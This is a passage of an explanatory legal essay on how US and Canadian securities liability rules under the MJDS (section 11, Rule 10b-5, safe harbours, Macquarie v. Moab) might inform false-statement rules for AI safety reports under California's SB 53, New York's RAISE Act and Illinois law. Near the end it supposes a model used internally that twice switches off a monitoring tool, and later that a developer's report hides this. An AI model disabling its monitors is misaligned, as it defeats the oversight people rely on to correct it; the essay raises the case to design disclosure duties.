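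A court can order any one defendant to pay the whole sum, and that defendant can then seek contributions from the others. This rule has two main exceptions. An underwriter normally owes no more than the total price of the shares it underwrote, which is $40 million for a bank that underwrote 2 million of the 10 million shares. Outside directors who didn't know of the falsehood generally pay only a share that reflects their responsibility. Buyers must sue within a year of when they discovered the falsehood, or should have discovered it, and within three years of the offering.

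This formula would be of little use to someone drafting an AI law, because it relies on shares having a price before and after the correction. A safety report has no price, and the people harmed by a false one may never have bought anything from the developer.

### The due diligence defence

Every defendant except the company can defeat a section 11 claim by proving that they took enough care. Lawyers call this defense *due diligence*, and the care required depends on who wrote the relevant part of the document.

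For the company's own statements, a director or underwriter must show that they investigated reasonably and believed, on reasonable grounds, that the statements were true. The standard of reasonableness is that of a "prudent man in the management of his own property". For a part that an expert prepared, the other defendants need only show that they didn't believe it was false and had no reasonable ground to. The same lighter test applies to passages taken from an official's statement or a public official document. The expert can be liable only for the part they prepared, but must meet the stricter test for it.

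In the mining example, the output figure is the company's own statement. An underwriter who took the finance director's word for it has hardly investigated. One who compared it with the refinery's receipts has a good defence, even if the receipts were forged well enough to fool a careful reader. The estimate of the mine's reserves is different, because an engineer certified it and consented to the use of her name. The underwriter may rely on her estimate without drilling new holes, unless there are signs that it is wrong.

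Underwriters may not be able to rely on auditors alone when there are red flags, according to Osler, which cites a 2004 ruling in the litigation over accounting fraud at the telecommunications company WorldCom. The firm also notes that Congress, the SEC and the courts have never prescribed steps that will always be enough. Underwriters therefore tend to check more than the minimum and keep records of what they checked.

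The defence also helps American buyers. The SEC rarely reviews an MJDS prospectus, and Canadian regulators usually finish reviewing a short one in about three business days, so banks and directors trying to protect themselves do much of the detailed checking. A developer's safety report normally has no underwriter. An AI law that copied only the company's liability would leave out the people whom section 11 gives a reason to check the company's work.

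The lighter test for experts and officials could also apply to AI safety reports. A developer's directors could rely on results from an outside laboratory or a government testing institute unless they had reason to doubt them. A drafter who adopted that rule would have to ask whether the developer gave the testers enough access to justify relying on their findings.

### Different deadlines for telling the truth

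Section 12(a)(2) lets the buyer return the shares to the seller and recover the price with interest, less any income she received from them. In the mining example, she would get back $20 a share for stock now worth $13. The seller isn't liable if it proves that it didn't know the statement was false and couldn't have found out with reasonable care.

Liability depends on the information the buyer had when she agreed to buy. A Canadian company may not expect this, because Canadian buyers make their final decision later. According to Osler, a Canadian buyer can withdraw for two business days after receiving the final prospectus. An American buyer usually commits on the basis of the preliminary prospectus and has no such right.

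Suppose the mining company discovers the mistake about its output after issuing the first version of the prospectus and corrects it in the final one. The Canadian buyer can read the correction and withdraw. The American buyer has already committed to buy, so the sellers may be liable to her even though the final prospectus is accurate. They can avoid this liability by sending her the correction before they confirm the sale.

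An AI regulator would face the same question about timing, since developers revise their reports. If a developer releases a model with a false report on Monday and corrects the report on Friday, lawmakers should specify whether the correction ends the violation or only limits the penalty.

### Fraud and the people behind it

Section 10(b) of the Exchange Act, and the SEC's Rule 10b-5 under it, apply far more widely than section 11. They cover annual reports, press releases and other public statements, and they protect sellers of shares as well as buyers. But investors have to prove scienter, which the Supreme Court has required since *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976). Lower courts generally accept recklessness as well as intent. The Supreme Court has also limited these claims to certain transactions connected with the United States, and treats only the person with ultimate authority over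 a statement as its maker.

Section 17(a) uses similar words but covers only offers and sales. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the SEC must prove scienter when it alleges a scheme to defraud, but not when it alleges that someone obtained money through an untrue statement. The SEC can therefore act against a company that was merely careless about its prospectus.

The mining company's liability depends on which provision applies. If the error came from a faulty scale, the investors' claim under Rule 10b-5 fails. The SEC may have a case under section 17(a) if someone should have noticed the error. Under section 11, the company owes damages whether or not anyone should have noticed it.

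Section 20(a) of the Exchange Act extends liability under the Act to anyone who controls a violator, such as a parent company, unless the controlling person acted in good faith and did nothing to induce the violation. The SEC can also pursue people who knowingly or recklessly gave a violator substantial help, but private investors cannot. Section 15 of the Securities Act covers controlling persons for claims such as those under section 11.

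Officers also sign certificates in their own names. One Form 40-F republished on the website CapEdge has four attached, because the chief executive and the chief financial officer each signed one under section 302 and another under section 906. The section 302 certificate also covers the company's disclosure controls, the procedures that bring important information to the officers' attention. An officer who honestly believed a false figure hasn't lied about it, but he can't truthfully certify that the controls work if he set them up to keep himself ignorant.

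Canada accepts these American certificates in place of its own if the company meets the American requirements behind them and files them with Canadian regulators, according to Davies' *Multijurisdictional Disclosure System* (2015). An officer can therefore satisfy both countries by signing one certificate, and can face American penalties if it is false.

Some AI safety reports may already fall under Rule 10b-5. If a listed developer publishes a false claim about its safeguards, and the claim matters to investors, shareholders who lost money when the truth came out may be able to sue. But securities law would compensate them only for their losses on the shares. It would not compensate people injured by the model, and it would be much less useful against a developer whose shares don't trade.

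### Filed and furnished documents

A company sends the SEC its filed Form 40-F and its furnished Form 6-K reports in the same way, according to Latham & Watkins (2018). The difference is that section 18 covers Form 40-F but not Form 6-K reports, which SEC Rule 13a-16, reproduced by PwC, expressly excludes.

Under Section 18 (U.S. Code, *Liability for misleading statements*, 2023), an investor must show that she relied on a false statement and that it affected the price at which she traded. The defendant must then prove that it acted in good faith and did not know the statement was false. Under Rule 10b-5, which also covers furnished documents, the investor must prove that the defendant had a guilty state of mind. A company that furnishes a document rather than filing it therefore does not have to prove its good faith and ignorance, but it remains liable for fraud.

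Section 18 is of limited practical benefit to investors because it requires them to have actually relied on the statement, which is hard to prove for thousands of people in one lawsuit. In Rule 10b-5 cases, by contrast, courts often presume that investors relied on a market price that reflected the company's public statements.

A furnished document can also become subject to stricter liability later. Securities Law Blog (2023) explains that foreign companies using Form F-3, an ordinary SEC registration form, can make a furnished Form 6-K part of their registration statement by referring to it. Form F-10 has a similar effect, because a Canadian short-form prospectus incorporates many of the company's earlier Canadian reports. Suppose the mining company furnishes a report on its output in March and incorporates it into a prospectus in June. Investors harmed by an honest mistake in the report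 have no claim under Rule 10b-5 before June, but once the report is in the prospectus, buyers of the new shares can sue over the same mistake under section 11.

Canadian rules can cause this without any decision by the SEC. They generally require a company to incorporate its marketing materials, including slides from investor presentations, into the Canadian prospectus. The American filing includes that prospectus, so the slides also become subject to section 11. Some offerings aimed mainly at the United States can use an exemption for slides, but Osler reports that companies sometimes decline it. To qualify, they would have to give Canadian buyers a contractual right to sue over the slides as read without the prospectus.

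The same could happen with AI reports, which often refer to technical papers, earlier reports and blog posts. If the host's law treats everything a report refers to as part of it, a developer could become strictly liable for an old blog post that nobody had checked with that liability in mind. A drafter could avoid this by limiting strict liability to documents the developer lists and attaches.

### How liability differs across the border

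Davies describes the American liability standard for an ordinary prospectus as similar to the Canadian one, although the content rules differ. The two countries have differed more on rights offerings.

A Canadian company could make a rights offering at home with a circular that was not legally a prospectus, so the Canadian statutes on false prospectuses didn't apply. When the company included the same circular in Form F-7 for its American shareholders, the circular became part of a registration statement under the Securities Act. This explains the mismatch the B.C. Securities Commission warned about in 2001.

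The Canadian Securities Administrators narrowed that gap in 2015. They let companies use rights circulars without a regulator's prior review and raised the limit on how many new shares a company could offer this way. They also gave shareholders who buy in these offerings the statutory right to sue that investors already had when they bought on the market. Canada thus replaced some checking before the offer with liability after it, and an AI regulator that accepts foreign reports without reading them could do the same.

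Canada caps damages in lawsuits over false statements to the market, unlike the US. Under Ontario's Securities Act, a company's total liability is capped at C$1 million or 5% of its market capitalization (the value of all its shares), whichever is greater. The cap is C$25 million for a company worth C$500 million, and C$1 million for any company worth less than C$20 million. This formula dates from the end of 2005, when the right to sue took effect, so calculating a real company's exposure requires checking the current statute. The cap does not apply when people who bought securities under a false prospectus sue over it.

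Damages under Rule 10b-5 have no cap tied to the company's size. Congress limited each investor's damages using the average share price in the 90 days after the correction, so that a brief panic doesn't inflate them. But the total can still be many times 5% of the company's value.

American law isn't always harsher. Suppose a false output figure in the annual report of a company worth C$500 million costs investors on the market C$60 million. If the finance director knew the figure was false, an American court could award the full C$60 million to investors whose trades the rule covers, while an Ontario court could order the company to pay at most C$25 million. If the faulty scale caused the error, the American fraud claim fails. The Ontario investors could still win damages, because they don't have to prove scienter or reliance for a company's main disclosure documents. But they need the court's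 permission to sue, and the company can defend itself by proving that it investigated reasonably.

Ontario therefore makes claims easier to prove than the United States does, but it also caps damages, which the United States does not. A drafter who wants to penalize honest mistakes in safety reports could reasonably borrow Ontario's cap to keep the penalties tolerable. The cap makes less sense for deliberate lies, because a company could treat it as a known price for deceiving people. Ontario lifts the cap for individuals who knew of the falsehood, but not for the company itself.

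### What companies and banks do about it

Because of section 11, underwriters build a due diligence defence before they sell any shares. They question the company's managers, read its contracts and records, and ask the auditors for a "comfort letter" about the figures. Outside directors usually read the filing before it first goes to the SEC and again shortly before it takes effect. The company also sends its officers and directors a questionnaire to find out whether they have information it must disclose.

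Underwriters also ask the lawyers for *negative-assurance letters*, often called 10b-5 letters. In these, a law firm confirms that nothing has come to its attention that led it to believe the document contains a material misstatement or misleading omission. The firm can't honestly sign the letter without taking part in the checking, though the letter doesn't guarantee that the document is true. Torys expect American lawyers, and in some cases Canadian lawyers, to provide one. Davies note that underwriters don't ordinarily ask for these letters in purely Canadian offerings, so the letters are a cost of American liability that the MJDS did not remove.

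Companies also write more than Canada requires, sometimes much more. Davies calls the result a "long form short form prospectus". This is the best evidence for critics who think retained liability brings back the second document that acceptance was supposed to eliminate. But the evidence is mixed, because companies add some of the material to address liability and some because American underwriters want a fuller account of the business to help sell shares to people who have never heard of the company. Osler and Torys mainly emphasize marketing. Much of the added text also repeats the company's other reports, and it has generally not lengthened the Canadian review.

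Liability has also led companies to disclose less. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act repealed a rule that had let companies include credit ratings, which are outside judgments of a company's debts, in registration statements without the rating agency's consent. The agencies were reluctant to consent because doing so would have made them liable as experts under section 11. According to Davies, many Canadian companies therefore took the ratings out of their American filings but left them in the Canadian prospectus.

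Section 11 would have held the rating agencies responsible only for their own ratings and let them defend themselves by proving reasonable care, but they still refused consent. Outside evaluators of AI models might refuse for the same reason, since their fees are also small compared with the possible damages.

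## When the document meets home rules but leaves out what the host would require

When companies cut credit ratings from their American filings, Canadian buyers could still read those ratings. A host faces a harder problem when a document follows every home rule but omits something the host's own forms require.

*Taking That First Step* (Goggins, 1990), a law-journal comment on the SEC's first proposal for the MJDS, describes an early example involving audit reports. If an auditor had serious doubts that a company would survive, American standards called for a paragraph about those doubts in the audit report. Canadian standards prohibited the paragraph if a note to the accounts already disclosed the problem. Goggins saw no real difference, because readers could learn of the danger either way. But a Canadian audit report that was true and followed the Canadian rules exactly could still mislead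 an American who knew only American practice. Seeing no such paragraph, that reader might conclude that the company was sound and never read the notes.

The SEC's proposal required an added comment for American readers when a Canadian document met Canadian rules but left out something American rules would require. The SEC could not require a comment for every difference between the two countries' rules without recreating the American form.

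### Why companies asked for a safe harbour

The SEC proposed the system in July 1989, together with the securities commissions of Ontario and Quebec. Under the proposal, a Canadian company that filed its home documents would not violate American disclosure rules. But the SEC warned in a footnote that investors could still bring an antifraud case alleging that a document was misleading because it omitted information that normally appears in an American filing.

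Several of those who wrote to the SEC asked for a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions. They included the Toronto Stock Exchange, the New York bar, two large Canadian companies (the telephone equipment maker Northern Telecom and the nickel producer Inco) and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

The case for a safe harbour was strong. The SEC was about to accept Canadian companies' home documents. If investors could then sue over a missing American item, a careful company would have its lawyers go through the American form line by line, ask whether a court might think each missing item mattered, and add the doubtful ones, which is much of the work of writing an American prospectus. Investors would also sue after the share price had fallen, when any omitted bad news looks important, and they could cite the SEC's own form as evidence that investors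 need the item. Goggins concluded that allowing such suits would "completely defeat the purpose" of the system, and he called a safe harbour a vital prerequisite.

The case against a broad safe harbour was also strong, because it would have given Canadian companies a protection that their American competitors lacked. An American company can fill in every line of the SEC's form and still owe damages if leaving out a fact makes one of its answers misleading. The safe harbour would have most benefited companies that knew of a damaging fact and knew that no Canadian rule required them to disclose it.

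The Financial Analysts Federation was the only letter writer, among those Goggins read, to object to the whole system. It wanted Canadian companies to meet full American requirements whatever they sold and whoever bought it, and thought anything less would be a "significant disservice to U.S. investors". On that view, accepting foreign documents is itself the problem, and no liability rule can fix it.

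Goggins's reasoning supports a narrower protection than the one he recommended. He worried about lawsuits over leaving out items that American rules require, but the letter writers had asked for a safe harbour from civil liability for any company that fully complied with the system.

### The SEC's answer

The SEC published a revised proposal in October 1990 and adopted the system in June 1991. It did not write a safe harbour into the rules, but it explained in the Federal Register that by accepting Canadian documents it was in essence adopting Canada's disclosure requirements as its own, as if it had copied each of them into the MJDS forms. A company that complies in good faith with the Canadian requirements, as Canadian regulators construe them, therefore also complies with the American disclosure requirements, even if it leaves out an item that an American company would have to include.

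The SEC added that it had never had a single list of required items. It used different forms for different types of company, and had long kept separate forms for foreign ones. If a document were misleading merely because it lacked an item from some other form, many filings the SEC already accepted would have been misleading too.

But the SEC repeated its warning in a footnote. Such an omission would not violate the disclosure requirements, but someone could still bring an antifraud case alleging that it made the document misleading. The companies therefore got part of what they wanted, though they still had to consider whether leaving out an item that US rules required made the rest of the document misleading.

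Under the SEC's reasoning, Canada's disclosure requirements are American requirements too, so a company that breaks one violates the rules of both countries. The SEC confirmed this, but decided that a violation would not automatically bar the company from using the MJDS for that offering. An AI regulator could likewise penalize a developer for breaking a foreign content rule but still accept its report. Withdrawing acceptance after any breach could force a developer to write a whole new report over a minor lapse.

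A judge might disagree with the SEC's explanation, which states the agency's view and is not part of the rules. Section 19(a) of the Securities Act gives companies some further protection by removing liability under that Act for anything done or omitted in good faith in conformity with an SEC rule. However, the SEC's Rule 408 requires companies to add whatever is needed to keep the required statements from misleading. A company that told a half-truth would not have complied with Rule 408, so section 19(a) would probably not protect it.

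### Whose requirements count under section 11

Section 11 lets buyers sue over a registration statement that omits a material fact "required to be stated therein". Buyers can therefore sue when a company says nothing about a whole subject, if a rule required the company to address it. For an MJDS prospectus, the buyer and the company could disagree about which rules apply.

The buyer could start from Schedule A of the Securities Act, which lists what a registration statement must contain. But section 7 lets the SEC drop items for a class of companies if it finds that the items don't apply to that class and that the filing will still contain disclosure "fully adequate for the protection of investors". When the SEC adopted the MJDS, it made a finding in nearly those words about Canadian documents. The company can therefore argue that it had to state only the facts that Canadian rules require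 and the few that the MJDS form adds. This is the better reading because it fits both the statute and the SEC's explanation.

Drafters of an AI law should take note of section 7. If a legislature writes its own list of what a safety report must contain and lets an agency accept foreign reports, it should also give the agency express power to waive the list. Otherwise a court might decide that the statute still requires every item, whatever the agency has announced.

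Suppose the gold-mining company is fighting a lawsuit over its dam, but its prospectus mentions neither the dam nor any litigation. If Canadian rules require companies to report major lawsuits, the company has omitted a required fact, and American buyers can sue under section 11 even though nothing it wrote was misleading. They would have to prove what Canadian law requires, probably with Canadian lawyers as witnesses. If only the ordinary American form has an item on lawsuits, the company has not breached any requirement that applies to it, so the buyers need to find a statement in the prospectus that the omission made misleading.

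A full prospectus that meets Canadian rules probably rarely omits something American law would require, because Canadian law demands full, true and plain disclosure of all material facts. A lawsuit big enough to move the share price significantly would have to appear even if no specific Canadian item covered it. The gap is mainly facts that a reasonable investor would consider important but that would not move the price much, which are material under the American test but not the traditional Canadian one. A host country is less exposed to missing information when the home country imposes a general duty of this kind than when it uses only a checklist. Most AI laws so far rely heavily on lists of topics.

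The SEC protected "good faith compliance" but did not explain whether a company complies in good faith when it honestly misreads a Canadian rule. A drafter could settle this by stating whether a reasonable mistake about foreign law is a defence.

Rule 408 requires a company to add material information only where the *required statements* would otherwise mislead. For an MJDS prospectus, those are mostly the statements that Canada requires, so the rule doesn't restore the American list. Suppose the mining company correctly reports that it produced 120,000 ounces last year, but omits that its processing mill burned down in January. Readers will take last year's output as a guide to this year's, so the company must mention the fire. If it leaves out a table of its largest customers that only an American form requires, Rule 408 doesn't oblige it to add the table unless the omission makes some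 other statement misleading.

For annual reports, the SEC went a little further. It explained in 1991 that Regulation 12B, which contains the counterpart of Rule 408, did not apply to companies using Form 40-F. Half-truths in those reports were still subject to the antifraud provisions and section 18.

### Silence after *Macquarie v. Moab*

The SEC's footnote referred broadly to documents that mislead "because information had been omitted". For many years it was unclear to what extent investors could sue over such omissions under Rule 10b-5, the main antifraud rule. The Supreme Court settled much of this in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024).

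Macquarie owned terminals that stored liquids, including a high-sulfur fuel oil used by ships. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a limit on sulfur in shipping fuel, to take effect in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its filings. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for that fuel had declined, and its shares fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie's silence about the limit was fraud, because an SEC rule, Item 303, requires companies to discuss known trends that are likely to affect their business.

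The Court unanimously held that a pure omission cannot support a claim under Rule 10b-5(b), which covers untrue and misleading statements. It prohibits omitting facts needed to make "the statements made" not misleading, so the investor has to identify a statement that the omission distorted. Breaking a disclosure rule such as Item 303 is not enough by itself. To illustrate the difference between a pure omission and a half-truth, the Court compared a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them only that he had dessert.

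The Court contrasted this wording with section 11, where Congress did create liability for omitting required facts. It did not decide whether a pure omission could violate the other two parts of Rule 10b-5, which cover fraudulent schemes and practices. It also noted that the SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules.

*Macquarie* gives Canadian companies much of the protection that the letter writers wanted in 1989. American rules allegedly required Macquarie Infrastructure to disclose what it left out, yet its silence still could not support the claim. A Canadian company that omits an item it never had to include is in a stronger position. But the ruling doesn't protect half-truths, and it gives companies a reason to write less. If a company adds a few reassuring sentences about its dam, an omission can make them misleading. The company avoids that risk by never mentioning the dam,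 though it may then breach a specific duty to discuss it.

### When Canada stopped checking rights circulars

This problem became a practical one for the MJDS on 8 December 2015, when Canada stopped reviewing in advance the circulars for exempt rights offerings (those without a full prospectus). Few companies had used the old procedure, because they found the review slow and costly. The new rules also let a company increase its share count by up to 100%, up from 25%, and send shareholders only a short notice saying where to find the circular.

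The SEC had designed Form F-7 to bring such offerings to American shareholders, but nobody was sure that the form still covered them. More than 25 Canadian companies used the new procedure over the next 14 months, and none registered its offering for American shareholders. The figure comes from *Use of Form F-7 for Canadian Rights Offerings under National Instrument 45-106* (2017), a letter in which the law firms Cassels Brock & Blackwell and Latham & Watkins asked the SEC's staff not to object to the form's use.

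An invented example shows what American shareholders could lose. A company has 10 million shares worth $10 each, and offers every shareholder one new share for $6 for each share they own. If everyone buys, the company has 20 million shares and is worth its original $100 million plus $60 million in new cash:

($100 million + $60 million) ÷ 20 million = $8 a share

A Canadian who owned 100 shares pays $600 and ends up with 200 shares worth $1,600, so she has lost nothing. An American who owned 100 shares and could not take part now has $800 worth of stock instead of $1,000, unless the company sells her rights for her and sends her the money. Some other investor who takes up her rights gets the benefit. (The total is the same if others buy the shares offered to Americans.)

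The law firms blamed the absence of registered offerings largely on uncertainty about the form. They may be right, but they were arguing for a particular outcome, and their letter doesn't give the number of companies that had used Form F-7 under the old Canadian rules. Some companies may have avoided registered offerings because of the cost of registration or because section 11 would have applied to their circulars.

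Their legal arguments for admitting exempt rights circulars on Form F-7 were better. The SEC had proposed a 25% limit for the form, based on Canada's, but dropped it in 1991 as unnecessary. It had also made the form take effect on filing, without waiting for word from a Canadian regulator. Form F-10 generally excludes offerings without a Canadian prospectus, but Form F-7 has no such exclusion, and in 1992 the SEC corrected Form F-10 to admit exempt rights circulars. Form F-7 requires companies to offer American shareholders terms at least as good as everyone else's, and Form F-10 does not. If only Form F-10 admitted these circulars, American shareholders could take part only through the form that gave them less protection.

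Later in 2017 the SEC's staff allowed companies to use Form F-7 for these offerings, on the understanding that they must still comply with American antifraud and liability provisions. Although Canada had removed a check, the staff kept accepting the documents and relied on liability to deter false ones.

That decision was fairly easy because Canada had cut the checking but not the content. According to Cassels Brock & Blackwell and Latham & Watkins, the new circular covered largely the same subjects as the old one. Canada also added a requirement that the company state in the circular that there is no material fact or material change about it that it has not generally disclosed. If the company can't truthfully say so, it must disclose whatever is missing. A company that hides a material fact and still includes the statement has said something untrue, so it can't defend itself by arguing that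 it merely stayed silent.

Suppose Canada had instead cut the circular to one page giving the price and the deadline. Under the SEC's 1991 reasoning, the US would then have required only that page and the few items the form adds. Investors could have sued only over false or misleading statements on the page, which would have contained very few statements. Keeping domestic liability can partly replace a foreign regulator's review, but it does little when that regulator stops requiring information.

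A host should therefore treat the two kinds of change differently. If its partner stops reviewing documents, the host can start reviewing some itself or rely more on penalties. If its partner drops a subject, the host has to require disclosure on that subject itself or go without the information. It should also settle in advance who will decide whether acceptance continues after a change, and how soon. Canadian companies and American shareholders spent more than a year without an answer because nobody at the SEC had to give one until the law firms asked.

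### A safety report that omits internal use

AI developers often use a new model internally before they release it, for example to write code or run experiments. Such a model can cause harm without reaching the public, for instance by disabling the software that monitors it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to cover catastrophic risks from internal use in their frontier AI frameworks and in their summaries for the state.

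Suppose a foreign country requires safety reports only about models offered to the public, and California decides to accept those reports in place of its own. A developer uses a new model internally for four months, during which the model twice switches off a monitoring tool. The developer then releases the model and files its foreign report, which correctly describes the tests it ran before release but does not mention the internal use.

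This is a pure omission, and California created the gap when it waived its own list. It would have been a half-truth if the developer had written that "the model did not evade oversight in any pre-release test". That sentence might be true, since both incidents happened outside the tests, but it would mislead readers about how the model behaves. A drafter has three main ways of dealing with these omissions.

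**A full safe harbour** would protect any developer that follows the foreign law in good faith from liability for what it leaves out. Developers would know which omissions were protected and could file the foreign report unchanged. But unless the foreign law banned half-truths, the safe harbour would protect the sentence about pre-release tests as well as the omission. It would also give developers a reason to lobby for weaker rules in the foreign country, since they could leave any subject that country dropped out of their California reports too. The state would have to prove a breach of foreign law before it could act on an omission.

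**Liability for half-truths only** would follow *Macquarie*. The developer would be liable for the sentence about pre-release tests, but not for saying nothing about internal use. It would have to check that what it wrote was not misleading, but not that the report covered every item on California's list. The state might therefore never learn about the monitoring tool. Developers would also have a reason to delete useful sentences that might expose them to liability, and courts would have to decide hard cases, such as whether a developer that calls its report a "complete risk assessment" has claimed to cover internal use. An investor can sell the shares of a company that discloses too little, but people whom a dangerous model might harm have no such choice, so silence is worse for them.

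**A short list of mandatory additions** would require every developer that files a foreign report to attach an account of internal use, and perhaps of one or two other subjects that the state considers essential. Leaving one out would breach California law, and the developer could not defend itself by saying it had merely stayed silent. The SEC did this when it required issuers using most MJDS offering forms to describe directors' indemnities, a subject Canadian law did not cover. The extra work is small for one host and one subject, but it grows if ten countries each add three different subjects or if the state adds an item after every accident. A list also can't cover dangers that nobody has foreseen.

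Liability for half-truths and a short list of additions work well together, because the list covers the silences that matter most to the host and liability covers what developers choose to write. Drafters should add the point that the SEC made in 1991, and put it in the law itself so that courts don't have to rely on an agency's explanation:

> An accepted report is not misleading merely because it omits information that this Act would otherwise require. A developer must add any material fact needed to keep the statements in the report from being misleading. A developer must also file an account of catastrophic risks from its internal use of the model, including any incident in which the model evaded oversight.

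The first sentence gives developers the narrow protection that Goggins's argument supports. The second keeps the duty in Rule 408, and the third requires the developer to disclose the two incidents with the monitoring tool.

A state that finds even this list too burdensome could require the developer only to name each subject on California's list that the foreign report does not cover. A line stating that the report omits internal use would take minutes to write, and a false claim to have covered the subject would be a misstatement. The state would then know to ask about internal use, though it still wouldn't know about the monitoring tool.

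## Writing the false-statement rule for AI safety reports

A host can punish a lie in an accepted foreign report only if its own law bans that lie. In 1991, the SEC could rely on the bans on false statements to investors that Congress had passed in the 1930s. Most of the equivalent rules for AI safety reports are less than three years old, and courts have hardly begun to interpret them.

California wrote the false-statement rule that other states copied. Section 22757.12(e) of SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, forbids frontier developers to make any "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer, which is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, also must not make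 such statements about its compliance with its frontier AI framework. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use nearly the same words. Illinois also took its penalties from New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

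Two broader laws also apply. Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. Section 5 of the FTC Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, act against deceptive practices in most industries.

| Rule | Speaker | Audience | State of mind | Defence | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
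|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers; only large ones face the penalty | Anyone | Carelessness is enough | Good faith and reasonableness, together | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | Anyone | As in California | As in California | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
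| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers; compliance claims by large ones | Anyone | As in California | As in California | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Providers of general-purpose models | The Commission, when it has requested information | Intent or negligence | Absence of both | The Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
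| FTC Act, section 5 | Most businesses | Consumers, including business customers | Irrelevant | The claim was true, immaterial or unlikely to mislead | The FTC | Usually an order first; then a little over $50,000 for each breach of the order |

The California and New York laws require every frontier developer to tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but their penalty clauses cover only large developers. A start-up that trains a powerful model with investors' money, before it has much revenue, could lie about the model without risking a fine under either law.

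### Whether the bans reach a foreign report

SB 53's ban on false statements extends beyond the documents that SB 53 requires and beyond readers in California. Read literally, it covers a sentence in a confidential report to the EU's AI Office. New York's original RAISE Act was narrower. It banned developers from "knowingly" making false or misleading statements or omissions in documents they produced under the Act, according to the National Law Review, so it would not have covered a report to the AI Office. The amendment removed the limit on documents, the knowledge requirement and the word "omissions". Without that word, New York's rule, like those of California and Illinois, covers half-truths but probably not silence on a whole subject.

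Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the three state laws as covering any developer whose models users in those states can access. A court might still hesitate to punish a foreign company for a false statement it wrote abroad and sent only to a foreign authority, because American courts usually presume that a state's laws apply only to conduct inside the state. The presumption matters much less once the developer has filed the same report with the state.

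A bigger limit is that the statement must concern catastrophic risk. All three laws define this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The European Code of Practice requires developers to assess harmful manipulation as well. Suppose a developer falsely reports to the AI Office that its model failed every test of its ability to manipulate large numbers of people, and California accepts the report. That statement may not concern catastrophic risk as California defines it. A state that accepts a whole foreign report should ban false statements anywhere in it.

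None of the three state laws defines "materially" or specifies whose decision the test depends on. A regulator, a customer or a worried neighbour might read a safety report, and each would care about different facts. If the developer files the full report in confidence, the regulator's staff may be the only readers, so a drafter could reasonably base the test on their judgement.

Article 101 covers foreign reports only when the Commission requests them. A report published in California would not become "information" supplied to the Commission just because an official in Brussels read it online. If the EU wanted to accept Californian reports, the Commission could formally request each one, and the developer would then face the fine for anything false, misleading or incomplete in its reply. The wording less clearly covers a model report that a developer sends under the voluntary code without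 a request, although a false one might be evidence that the developer had broken its duties under the Act.

The FTC's deception power doesn't depend on which government a document was written for, but the statement must be likely to mislead consumers about something that affects their choices. A confidential filing in Brussels would not mislead them, but the developer's marketing could if it quoted the filing.

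### Acceptance clauses that weaken the ban

Illinois and New York both copied SB 53's provision for accepting federal incident-reporting standards, with changes that affect the false-statement ban. New York deems a developer that meets the federal standard to comply only with the subdivision on incident reports, and requires it to send the state a copy of each federal report. The engrossed text of Illinois's SB 315, the version with the first chamber's amendments, deems the developer to comply with "this Act". A developer could argue that this includes the ban on false statements. California and New York ruled out that argument by limiting deemed compliance to a smaller part of the law. Illinois could answer that the protection applies only "to the extent that" the developer meets the federal standard.

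A different bill in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444, came closer to accepting foreign rules. It would deem compliant any developer that agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice. A developer could also comply through an agreement with a federal agency, which it would have to certify to the attorney general. The bill bans false statements and material omissions in that certification, but the ban doesn't cover developers that take the European route. Because the bill would also shield compliant developers from liability for some severe harms, a developer could gain a lot by falsely claiming to follow the European rules. A drafter who borrowed the bill's approach should therefore require certification for both routes.

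### How California narrowed its clause

In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53 was lighter from the start, but its ban on false statements had no exception when an Assembly committee considered it on 16 July 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) sets out amendments that would have extended the ban to a developer's statements about following its own safety protocol. The committee also graded the penalties:

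- up to $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no serious danger, with 30 days to fix a first one;
- up to $100,000 for a violation that was either knowing or dangerous, but not both;
- up to $1 million for a knowing and dangerous violation, and up to $10 million for each later one.

The Assembly then amended the bill so heavily on the floor that it had to go back to the committee, as the chair explained at the September hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The new version added the exception for good faith, cut the maximum penalty to $1 million and dropped the grades of penalty. It also removed independent audits, which were to start in 2030. The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) describes these changes as addressing opponents' concerns. But the legislature also widened the ban, which had covered only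 large developers in the July text.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which opposed the bill, called a $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for a further concession of at least 60 days to fix a violation before any penalty. The enacted law has no such period. The groups' complaint was fair for late or incomplete documents, which the July version would have treated leniently. But a right to fix violations shouldn't cover deliberate lies, because a developer could then lie and correct the report only if someone noticed.

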